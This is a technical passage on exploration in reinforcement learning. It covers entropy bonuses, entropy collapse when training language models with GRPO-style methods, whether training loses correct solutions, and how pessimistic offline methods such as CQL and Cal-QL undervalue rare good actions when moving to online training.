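An entropy bonus adds τH to the reward that the agent maximizes, where τ is a temperature. At the best policy under this new objective, moving a little probability from B to A brings no net gain. Per unit of probability, the move costs the gap g between the two rewards and adds ln(π(B)/π(A)) to the entropy. The two effects cancel when:

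π(A)/π(B) = e^(−g/τ)

These are the same probabilities as in softmax selection. The table shows where they settle in the running example, before and after A improves.

| Temperature | A's probability while it pays −1 | B's probability once A pays +1 | Reward then lost per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 27% | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.055% | 7.6% | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.67% | 0.0033 |

The last column shows the bias that a permanent bonus leaves. A temperature high enough to keep A in regular use during the penalty also makes the agent choose B more than a quarter of the time after A has become better. Lowering the temperature until this loss is negligible leaves A with almost no protection.

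As with softmax selection, the protection shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, because halving it squares the ratio of A's probability to B's. Designers often anneal the bonus, gradually reducing it to zero, which removes the protection completely. But the policy takes time to reach these low levels. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's probability would take more than 10 million steps to fall to the level in the table's last row, so it may stay well above that level in a shorter run.

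A bonus is less effective at rescuing an action that has already become rare. With two actions, the average change in A's preference is:

ηp(1 − p)[Δ + τ ln((1 − p)/p)]

Here p is A's probability, η is the learning rate and Δ is A's reward minus B's. The second term in the brackets, which comes from the bonus, grows as A becomes rarer, but the factor p outside the brackets shrinks much faster. Suppose A's probability has fallen to one in a million by the time A improves. If the designer then adds a bonus with a temperature of 0.1, A's probability recovers to 50% in about 2.8 million steps instead of 10 million.

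*Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (Lu, Aghaei and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias by reducing the entropy bonus in stages, and proves convergence to the optimal policy under some additional assumptions. It proves no theoretical advantage over training without a bonus, but in practice the bonus made agents more robust to bad starting policies. The analysis assumes fixed rewards. If action A improves after the last stage, little of the bonus remains to help the agent discover the change.

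### Entropy collapse in language models

Much recent work on policy entropy concerns language models trained on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or code with unit tests. The model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each problem. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of every token in the response.

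A penalized action in this setting is a response, or a choice of token within it, that led to a wrong answer. Its true value can rise later even though the task stays the same, because the model may learn to complete an approach it previously got wrong.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding, without taking steps to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Accuracy R followed a simple curve:

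R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a. A run that starts at an entropy of 0.6, for example, has made 87% of its possible accuracy gain by the time entropy falls to 0.1. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

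Despite this curve, a model can become more accurate without giving up entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a self-adjusting bonus to hold entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, kept rising and ended above that of a model trained without the bonus.

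Conversely, a model can lose nearly all its entropy and remain fairly accurate. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with one run of each. The ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the two models trained with it solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

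Yu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the fact that average entropy combines different kinds of uncertainty. It may fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, words the same solution in fewer ways, or has dropped a correct method. Only the last is a case of undervaluation. To detect it, they sorted correct solutions by method and calculated the effective number of methods, using the exponential of the entropy as above. This number fell to some extent in every trained model they could assess.

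### A logged collapse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) documents one collapse in detail. As Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to answer questions with a search tool, its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

Entropy adds up over a response, so over 100 tokens the two numbers become totals of 18.8 and 7.0. These are equivalent to about 150 million equally likely responses at the start and 1,100 at the end. As the agent's responses became more alike, so did their rewards. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from that problem. More training would therefore not have helped, although the run did not crash and the reward only looked flat.

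Verma also found an earlier warning sign in later runs of the search agent. The number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. The suggested warning threshold is 1.5 times the normal number, but it comes from these runs alone. Auditors of other kinds of agents would need to find a comparable measure of behavior.

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities add to 100%, so any probability a penalized response loses must go to the other responses. Under the plain softmax update, a penalty lowers the preference for the sampled response and raises the preference for each other response in proportion to that other response's probability. The table shows the effect of a single reward of −1 on a policy with four possible responses and a learning rate of 1.

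| | Before | After a penalty on response 3 | After a penalty on response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 70% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Response 2 | 19% | 13.6% | 26.4% |
| Response 3 | 10% | 2.4% | 12.7% |
| Response 4 | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Entropy | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

A penalty on response 3 makes only response 1 more likely, and response 1 was already the most likely. Responses 2 and 4 also become less likely, although the model did not sample them. If response 4 is correct, the model is now 40% less likely to produce it because a different response failed. A penalty on response 1 instead makes all the alternatives more likely.

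*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar rule for individual tokens. A token counts as likely if its probability is above e^−H, which is 43% in the table's first column.

| | Token rewarded | Token penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Penalties as a whole are not the main cause of entropy collapse. Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct responses but stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones. This is because a model mostly samples likely tokens, so rewards mostly make likely tokens likelier, while penalties mostly make them less likely. Jin and colleagues also traced the collapse mainly to rewarded tokens. Penalties on rare tokens have less effect on average entropy, but they make those tokens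 even rarer, so the model is less likely to try them again.

Both the table and the rule assume that each response or token has its own preference, which is not true of a real network.

### The limits set by sampling and clipping

Suppose a correct response has a probability of 0.001. GRPO can reinforce it only when it appears in a group. With 16 samples per group, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so the first appearance takes 63 groups on average.

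GRPO and PPO also use clipping to limit how far an update can change a token's probability. They divide the token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual settings, they stop pushing a rewarded token's probability up once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stop pushing a penalized token's probability down once it falls below 0.8. One clipped update can therefore raise a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.0012, though a large step can overshoot this limit slightly.

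At first, sampling limits learning, because the response is absent from 98.4% of groups and the cap has no effect in those groups. Once the response appears, the cap limits the update if the learning rate is high enough to reach it. The response then stays rare, and training has to wait for it to be sampled again. If the response depends on a single rare token, raising its probability from 0.001 to above 0.5 takes 35 updates at the full 20% increase, and about 390 groups in total.

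DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper cap to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. In this example, that reduces the requirement to 26 updates and about 300 groups. Even with no cap, the average wait would be at least 63 groups, because the response takes that long on average to be sampled once. Larger groups would contain the response more often, but the model would have to generate more responses per group.

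The cap is less restrictive when a response is rare because it contains many moderately uncertain tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each also give a total probability of about 0.001. If one update raises each to 0.6, the probability of the whole response increases about sixfold. A token with a probability above about 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping therefore mainly affects rare tokens, as Hao and colleagues confirmed by counting clipped tokens at the start of training.

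GRPO's group averaging creates another obstacle that a higher cap cannot remove. If the rare response is the only correct one in a group of 16, its advantage is about 3.9, which strongly reinforces it. But if the other 15 responses are also correct because the model always solves the problem by its usual method, all the advantages are zero and the rare method is not reinforced.

Some designers also exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained their models with a cutoff that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. With this cutoff, if one action has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the agent never samples the second. The agent is no longer sampling from its full policy, so the theorem that a softmax agent always eventually retries an action does not apply.

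### Remedies tested on language models

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, raising the upper cap to 1.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Reducing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72, which lets penalized tokens lose more probability per batch, produced the worst collapse.

Increasing the number of updates per batch of responses from one to four made entropy fall faster with the usual caps and rise faster with the higher one. The first update always starts at a ratio of 1, but by the later ones the policy has changed, so the responses are slightly off-policy. The extra updates improved the reward in training but raised average accuracy on new mathematics problems by less than 1 percentage point. Less varied training problems also led to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on 17,000.

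The higher cap worked less well for Verma, whose search agent still collapsed, though later. A higher cap only makes it easier for rare tokens to become more likely, so rewards for likely tokens can still lower entropy.

Entropy bonuses are hard to tune for language models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 stabilized entropy but did not improve accuracy over other baselines. Verma found no stable setting for a fixed bonus. Jin and colleagues succeeded with an adjustable bonus, which raises the coefficient when entropy is below a target and lowers it when entropy is above.

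The size of the vocabulary helps explain the difficulty. Suppose a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, of which one is right and the rest are equally bad. To keep the total probability of the bad tokens down to 1%, the bonus must leave each with a probability of about one in ten million. It gives a useful token with an equally low estimated value no more protection than the bad ones.

Cui and colleagues instead target the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. They identify these tokens from the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Their Clip-Cov method excludes a small random selection of these tokens from the update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to the tokens' probabilities. The next table gives average scores over seven mathematics tests.

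| Method | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher cap | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Verma combined Clip-Cov with the higher cap and kept the search agent's entropy in a usable range for 750 steps. But one model that Yu and colleagues trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 within 400 steps, as its responses grew to the maximum length and stopped giving a final answer. Almost every response then failed, which left no differences in reward to learn from. Designers who use these methods still need to monitor accuracy and response length.

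### Are correct solutions lost or only rarer?

A common test of whether training has made a model lose some of its solutions is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them as k increased. With 32-billion-parameter models and 128 attempts, the base model solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics test. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K school mathematics problems it could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

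A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and training raises one chance to 100% and lowers the other to 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 5% to 50%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts falls from 99.9% to 50.6%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training achieves. The evidence shows that some correct solutions became rarer, but not that the model can no longer produce them. A softmax policy gives every token a positive probability, so training does not reduce the probability of any finite response to exactly zero. If a model has a chance s of solving a problem on each attempt, n attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Even 8,192 failures in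 a row show only that s is probably below 0.04%.

However, the sampling settings can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95. At that temperature, a token with a probability of 0.1%, competing with one at 99.9%, drops to about 0.001%, and the cutoff then removes it. An auditor who wants to know what remains in the policy should test at a temperature of 1 without a cutoff.

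In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the questions each model solved at least once within a fixed number of attempts, up to 16,384 on some tasks. They tested ProRL-1.5B-v2, which was trained for unusually long with several measures to sustain exploration. It solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Every model in their main comparison lost more questions than it gained.

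These counts make the imbalance look larger than it is, because the base model already solved most of the questions, leaving more to lose than to gain. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the questions its base model could solve and gained 5.7% of those the base model could not. On mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. Some of the gains and losses are also due to chance, since a question with a success rate of 1 in 8,192 has a 37% chance of showing no success in 8,192 attempts.

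Later work supports parts of both positions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had made existing solutions more common. The study also acknowledges that longer training can modestly improve reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work in which long training with periodic resets found strategies absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model.

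Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), presents the counterargument that these algorithms cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. This is true for a single problem, but a model trains on many. If a solution needs ten choices that each have a probability of 1%, the model would produce it about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the model learns each choice from easier problems and raises its probability to 90%, it would produce the full solution in about 35% of attempts. Whether the base model already had this solution then depends partly on what counts as having it.

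The number of attempts at which trained models fall below their base models varies widely. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on GSM8K. GRPO left them below their base models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of a model and move its parameters toward those that score well, raised the average at both numbers of attempts. But in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that on harder problems from the AIME, a GRPO-trained model still led its base model at 16 attempts, 40% to 30%.

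Zhang and colleagues also showed that a model can gain accuracy without losing as many alternatives. They generated responses with the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain in single-attempt accuracy. Over 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. It takes more compute, because both models have to run at every token.

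The same study includes an experiment that works like a forced trial. The trained model usually began its responses with the word "Alright", while the base model began in many different ways. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and then continue on its own, its accuracy rose from 10% to 13.2%. An auditor can similarly test an abandoned solution by supplying its first few tokens and measuring how often the model goes on to reach a correct answer.

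## Offline pessimism and the move to online training

An agent training online may eventually retry an avoided action if its policy still gives that action some probability, but an agent training offline can't, because it takes no actions during training. Designers usually make an offline agent pessimistic by lowering its value estimates where its dataset has few records. This prevents serious mistakes, but it also lowers the values of good actions that are rare in the data. Actions that the data-collecting agent stopped taking after a penalty will be among the rare ones. An offline agent that later continues its training online starts with these low values.

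### Why offline agents need pessimism

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an offline agent cannot correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, so the error can survive training and determine what the agent does afterward.

Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes the problem worse, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose action B has 1,000 records with an average reward of 0.5, and ten other actions have one record each. The rewards for those ten actions have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There is a 97.5% chance that at least one of the ten recorded rewards exceeds 0.5, so an agent that compares plain averages will almost always choose an action worse than B. If the agent subtracts 2/√n from each average of n records, B scores 0.44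 and a single reward has to exceed 2.44 to beat it, which reduces the chance of a mistake to about 7%.

In tasks with many steps, bootstrapping spreads such errors. The update for one action uses the estimated value of the next action, which the data may not include for that state. The data then cannot correct an overestimate, and further updates pass it back to earlier actions. Kumar and colleagues compared their pessimistic method with others on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, scored −1.9 when it learned from the recordings alone. Copying the expert's actions scored 107, and the pessimistic method scored 104.8.

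A general remedy is pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the reverse of the usual approach to exploration:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty about action a in state s. An optimistic online agent would add a similar term so that it collects the missing data. The pessimistic agent subtracts the penalty, so it avoids actions with little data even if their true values are high. The reductions accumulate because the agent applies the penalty at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step lowers a long-run value by 10.

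### What pessimism guarantees

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the benefit with a bandit problem. Let R(a) be the true average reward of action a, and let R⁻(a) be the lower end of a confidence interval for it. The agent chooses the action â with the highest lower end. If the intervals are valid, then for any other action a:

R(a) − R(â) ≤ R(a) − R⁻(a)

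This holds because the true reward of â is at least R⁻(â), which is at least R⁻(a). The agent's reward therefore falls short of the reward of any action a by at most the amount by which it underestimates a. If a good action has many records, this amount is small, even when the data cover the other actions badly.

Jiang and Xie give a similar result for tasks with many steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with any chosen policy is at most a constant multiple of:

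[V/(1 − γ)] × √[C × log(|F||Π|/δ) / n]

Here n is the number of records, V is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor. |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies the algorithm considers. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the chosen policy takes an action in a state and how often that combination appears in the data. Without pessimism, the corresponding bound uses the C of the worst-covered policy the algorithm considers.

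The proof assumes that the set of value functions contains the true value function for every policy. It also assumes that applying the standard update for the chosen policy to any function in the set gives another function in the set.

Suppose action A makes up 1% of the data in the running example and B makes up 99%. C is then 100 for a policy that always takes A and about 1.01 for one that always takes B. The bound is about ten times as wide for A, and the agent would need roughly 100 times as many records to get the same guarantee for A as for B. If A never appears in the data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee relative to A. An agent that always takes B can satisfy its guarantee relative to B and still lose 0.5 on every choice compared with A.

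### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, is pessimistic without estimating uncertainty directly. For a single state, it minimizes this loss:

α[Σ μ(a)Q(a) − Σ π_β(a)Q(a)] + ½ Σ π_β(a)[Q(a) − y(a)]²

In this formula α is the strength of the pessimism, not the step size. The distribution π_β gives the share of each action in the data, and y(a) is the usual learning target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The loss has three parts:

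- The sum with μ pushes values down. Designers choose μ to favor the actions the agent currently rates highly, since these are the ones whose overestimates would do most harm.
- The sum with π_β inside the first brackets pushes values up in proportion to each action's share of the data.
- The squared error pulls each value toward its target, and it also weights actions by their share of the data.

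In a task with one state and one step, y(a) is the average recorded reward r(a). At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero for every action:

α[μ(a) − π_β(a)] + π_β(a)[Q(a) − r(a)] = 0

Dividing by π_β(a) and rearranging gives the solution:

Q(a) = r(a) − α[μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1]

If μ and the data give an action the same probability, its value equals its average reward. CQL lowers the value if μ gives the action a higher probability than the data do, and raises it slightly if μ gives it a lower probability.

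Suppose the agent that collected the data had almost stopped taking A, so that A makes up 1% of the records. Every recorded trial of A gave a reward of +1, and α is 0.1. If μ gives both actions a probability of 50%, the values are:

Q(A) = 1 − 0.1(0.5/0.01 − 1) = −3.9

Q(B) = 0.5 − 0.1(0.5/0.99 − 1) = 0.55

In a common version of CQL, μ is the softmax of the current values, so μ(A) falls along with A's value and the downward push on A weakens. The values settle at about −0.88 for A and 0.52 for B, where μ(A) = 0.198. A's value is then almost as low as the −1 that the original penalty produced. The agent now rates B 1.4 higher than A, although A is better by 0.5 and the dataset contains no bad results for A.

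B's value of 0.52 is slightly too high, which the theory allows. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average value under the policy is a lower bound on the true average, even though individual values can be too high. In this example the average weighted by μ is 0.24, while the true average is 0.60. Without the sum that pushes values up, CQL would underestimate every action, and the average would be even lower.

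### Good actions that are rare in the data

The reduction in A's value depends on A's share of the data. The table shows the values for α = 0.1 when μ is the softmax of the values and A's recorded rewards are all +1.

| A's share of the data | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −2.72 | 0.50 |
| 1% | −0.88 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.55 |

A has to make up about 9% of the data before CQL rates it above B, regardless of the dataset's size. With 10,000 records, 100 of them trials of A, the penalty of 2/√n gives A a value of 0.8 and B a value of 0.48, but CQL with α = 0.1 still values A at −0.88. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed for their lower bound shrinks as the dataset grows, so a designer who keeps α fixed can end up with more pessimism than the theory requires. When A makes up 1% of the data, CQL prefers it only if α is below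 about 0.0101.

CQL also lowers A's value more when A's recorded rewards are higher, because the softmax gives more weight to actions with higher estimated values. If every recorded trial of A had given −1, CQL would lower its value by 0.8, to −1.8. With rewards of +1, it lowers the value by 1.88. At a 1% share, A's average reward would have to exceed about 5.45 before CQL rated it above B.

CQL therefore lowers its value estimates most for actions with high recorded rewards and a small share of the data. Those rewards may just be due to luck, which pessimism is meant to guard against. But an action may also fit this description because the earlier agent largely abandoned it after a penalty and it has since improved. CQL treats both cases alike because its formula contains only data shares and average rewards.

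Another result from Kumar and colleagues shows how closely the agent stays to the data. If μ is the agent's own policy, maximizing CQL's values is equivalent to maximizing the estimated return minus a penalty for departing from π_β. For a task with one state and two actions, the best probability of A under this objective is:

π_β(A) + Δ × π_β(A)[1 − π_β(A)]/(2α)

Here Δ is the difference in average recorded reward, which is 0.5 in the running example. By the formula, offline training raises A's probability from 1% to only 3.5%, although A is the better action.

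CQL can still learn from mixed data. On a dataset of random and expert recordings of a simulated two-legged walker, Kumar and colleagues reported a score of 91.1 for CQL, while none of the other methods scored above 2.7. But CQL appears to do worse when expert records are rarer. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) trained it on datasets of one million records, and its score fell as the share of random behavior rose from 50% to 90%. The total number of expert records also fell, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a smaller share from that of fewer expert records.

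To address this, Zhang and colleagues group similar records and sample the smaller groups more often. In the running example, if A and B formed two groups and the algorithm sampled them equally, A's value would rise from −0.88 to 0.98. Lucky results in small groups would get the same extra weight, so the method also penalizes unfamiliar actions more heavily near the rare records.

### Why pessimistic agents unlearn

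Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that a pessimistic CQL agent often gets worse at first when it moves to online training. They trained agents offline to pick up an object, using camera images, and then continued the training online. CQL's values had been far below the true returns, and they jumped when online training began. The agent lost much of its skill and recovered only as the values reached the right range.

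This happens because new actions get realistic values while the old ones are still too low. Suppose B's true reward is 0.5 and a third action, C, has a true reward of 0, but offline training has left their values at −5 and −6. The agent tries C before it has corrected B's value. With a step size of 0.5, C's value rises to −3, so the agent switches from B to a worse action. If both values had started 5.5 higher, the same trial would have raised C's value only from −0.5 to −0.25, and the agent would have kept choosing B. When actions are continuous, such as the forces applied by a robot's motors, almost every exploratory action differs slightly from the ones in the data, so the agent can make this mistake often.

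Low values can therefore have opposite effects. If all of an agent's values are too low, it switches actions too easily because almost any new result looks good. If only A's value is too low and B's is accurate, the agent switches too little. Raising all the values by the same amount solves the first problem but not the second, because A stays just as far below B.

Cal-QL, or calibrated Q-learning, prevents values from falling too far. It changes one line of CQL by replacing Q(a) in the sum that pushes values down with:

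max[Q(a), V_ref]

V_ref is the value of a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. Nakamoto and colleagues estimate it from recorded returns. Once an action's value falls below V_ref, the algorithm stops pushing it down.

In the running example, the average reward in the data is 0.505. Cal-QL keeps A's value at this level, while B's settles at 0.548. B still ranks first, but a single retrial at a step size of 0.1 would raise A's value to 0.554, above B's. Starting from CQL's −0.88, A would need 13 retrials to overtake B. The floor helps A this much because most of the data comes from B, which is a reasonably good action. If the earlier policy had earned little, the floor would be much lower.

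Nakamoto and colleagues ran tests on 11 tasks in which simulated robots walked through mazes, operated kitchen appliances or handled objects. The table gives average scores out of 100. IQL is an offline method that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions.

| Method | Before online training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 |
| CQL offline, then SAC online | 42 | 29 |

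Cal-QL had the best final score on nine of the tasks. On one of these, rotating a pen in a robot hand, Cal-QL's score rose from 79 to 99 while CQL's fell from 55 to 13. The last row shows that removing the pessimism when online training starts can be harmful, even if the agent keeps training on the offline data.

The floor matters most when the data are narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues compared CQL and Cal-QL on two datasets for a maze task. With varied data, CQL's values were already above the floor in almost all cases, and the two methods performed alike. With data from a fixed route, CQL's values were much too low, and its performance dropped at the start of online training and did not recover, while Cal-QL's performance did not drop.

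### The downward spiral

Online training can also lower values further before it raises them. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied agents that discard the offline dataset when they go online. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL agents fell almost to zero and did not recover. Cal-QL recovered but hardly improved on its original performance.

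Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a downward spiral in the value estimates. During online training, the agent reaches state-action pairs that were rare in the offline data and that pessimistic training has given low values. Bootstrapping then uses these low values as targets for the actions that led there.

Suppose the running example continues forever with a discount factor of 0.99, so that always taking B is worth 50. The agent values B correctly in familiar states but reaches an unfamiliar state where it values every action at 10. The target for the action that led there is 0.5 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.4, so the update pulls a correct estimate of 50 toward 10.4. If that estimate falls all the way to 10.4, the target for the preceding action is about 10.8. The estimates fall even though no reward was worse than expected. If the agent keeps using CQL's loss, the penalty pushes the values of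 untried actions down further.

Continuing to train on the offline data reduces this effect, but Zhou and colleagues found that it also slows later learning. Their alternative, Warm-start RL, works in three steps:

- The agent keeps its offline policy and value estimates but discards the dataset.
- It collects 5,000 steps of experience online without changing its policy.
- It then trains with SAC, without the offline penalty. It uses ten value networks and makes four updates for every new step.

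The warm-up gives the agent data from the states its own policy visits before any update can change that policy. With the warm-up, value estimates no longer collapsed in the experiments, and skipping it made the results worse or much more variable. Using 5,000 records from the old dataset was less effective than collecting new experience. With the same warm-up, an agent trained with Cal-QL's loss learned much more slowly than one trained with SAC, so both the warm-up and the removal of the penalty were important.

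Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to insert a plastic block into a frame. The offline agent succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and seven minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20.

With Warm-start RL, performance still drops at first but recovers quickly. The warm-up may not provide evidence about a penalized action, because it contains only the actions that the offline policy takes. In the running example, the 5,000 warm-up steps include about 990 trials of A if the policy takes A with its softmax probability of 19.8%, but none if the policy always takes the action with the highest value.

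### Keeping the penalty during online training

A CQL agent that keeps using its penalty online may never come to prefer A, however often it retries that action. With ε-greedy selection and ε = 0.1, A makes up 5% of the new data, and at that share CQL values A at 0.25 and B at 0.54. So the agent still prefers B even though it keeps receiving +1 from A. Without the penalty, it would switch to A after 13 retrials, which would take about 260 visits.

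The result depends on how the agent explores. If it instead chose actions by softmax at a temperature of 1, it would take A on about 20% of its visits from the start. A's share of the online dataset would soon exceed the required 9%, and A's value would rise above B's.

*ANCHOR* (2026) also suggests that the penalty can limit online learning. The study removed the offline data from online training and compared CQL agents with and without the penalty. It concluded that pessimism helps offline training but can become restrictive once the agent has to improve on what the data contain. Removing the offline data often caused a sharp initial drop in performance, as Zhou and colleagues had found.

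### Starting online with new value estimates

Another option is to train the online agent from scratch, so that it inherits no pessimistic values. RLPD, which Philip Ball and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this and draws half of each training batch from the offline dataset. In the running example, such an agent would learn from the records that A gives +1 and B gives 0.5, and it would start taking A. If A's good results had been luck, the agent would find out by taking it, so it doesn't need offline pessimism. Many online algorithms still use the lower of two value estimates as a milder precaution.

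The disadvantage is that the agent starts with an untrained policy, which can be costly or dangerous on real equipment. Results are mixed on whether offline training is worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues found that RLPD learned faster than a standard Cal-QL agent in three environments, but that Warm-start RL did better than RLPD. Nakamoto and colleagues found that Cal-QL generally matched or exceeded RLPD's final performance, and lost less reward during training, when both made 20 updates per step. On the robot arm, a method based on RLPD had no successes in 20 attempts after 50 minutes.

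Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, keep the offline policy but replace its critic. During offline training, the agent only learns to imitate the recorded actions. Before going online, it trains a new critic on the same data for 0.5% of the total training steps.

On a task where a simulated robot arm arranges three cubes, the new critic's values rose quickly online, while the values of a critic trained throughout the offline phase stayed low. The method raised one algorithm's final success rate on a puzzle task from less than 40% to about 70%. The two approaches performed about equally well in many other comparisons, including most of those on a second set of robot tasks.

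These algorithms had no explicit penalty on values. Li and colleagues suggest that the low values came from the many failed attempts in the data, whose poor returns spread to earlier actions through bootstrapping, but they did not isolate this cause in an experiment. A new critic removes only one source of avoidance. If the policy learned by imitation to take A 1% of the time, it will still rarely take A until the critic's higher estimate changes the policy.

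### Balancing pessimism and optimism

The right amount of pessimism depends partly on whether the online task matches the one in the data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained several policies on the same offline data, ranging from one that maximized predicted reward to one that minimized uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was unchanged, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the physics and rewards. Four more controlled tests showed the same reversal.

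The study's method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of policies with different balances. It selects a few candidates with a short test on the online task. At each step, a bandit algorithm chooses one of them based on the current state, and the agent trains only that policy. The next table gives average scores over 12 datasets after 100,000 online steps. MBPO is an online method that learns a model of the environment without offline training.

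| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |

Keeping several policies seems useful in itself. A version of HiP3 with only one policy had a lower average score on all 12 changed tasks. But on the three unchanged tasks whose data combined moderately skilled and expert behavior, HiP3 scored lower than at least one older method that stays close to the data. On the walker task, Cal-QL scored 109.6 and HiP3 scored 79.3. HiP3 still loses some performance when online training begins.

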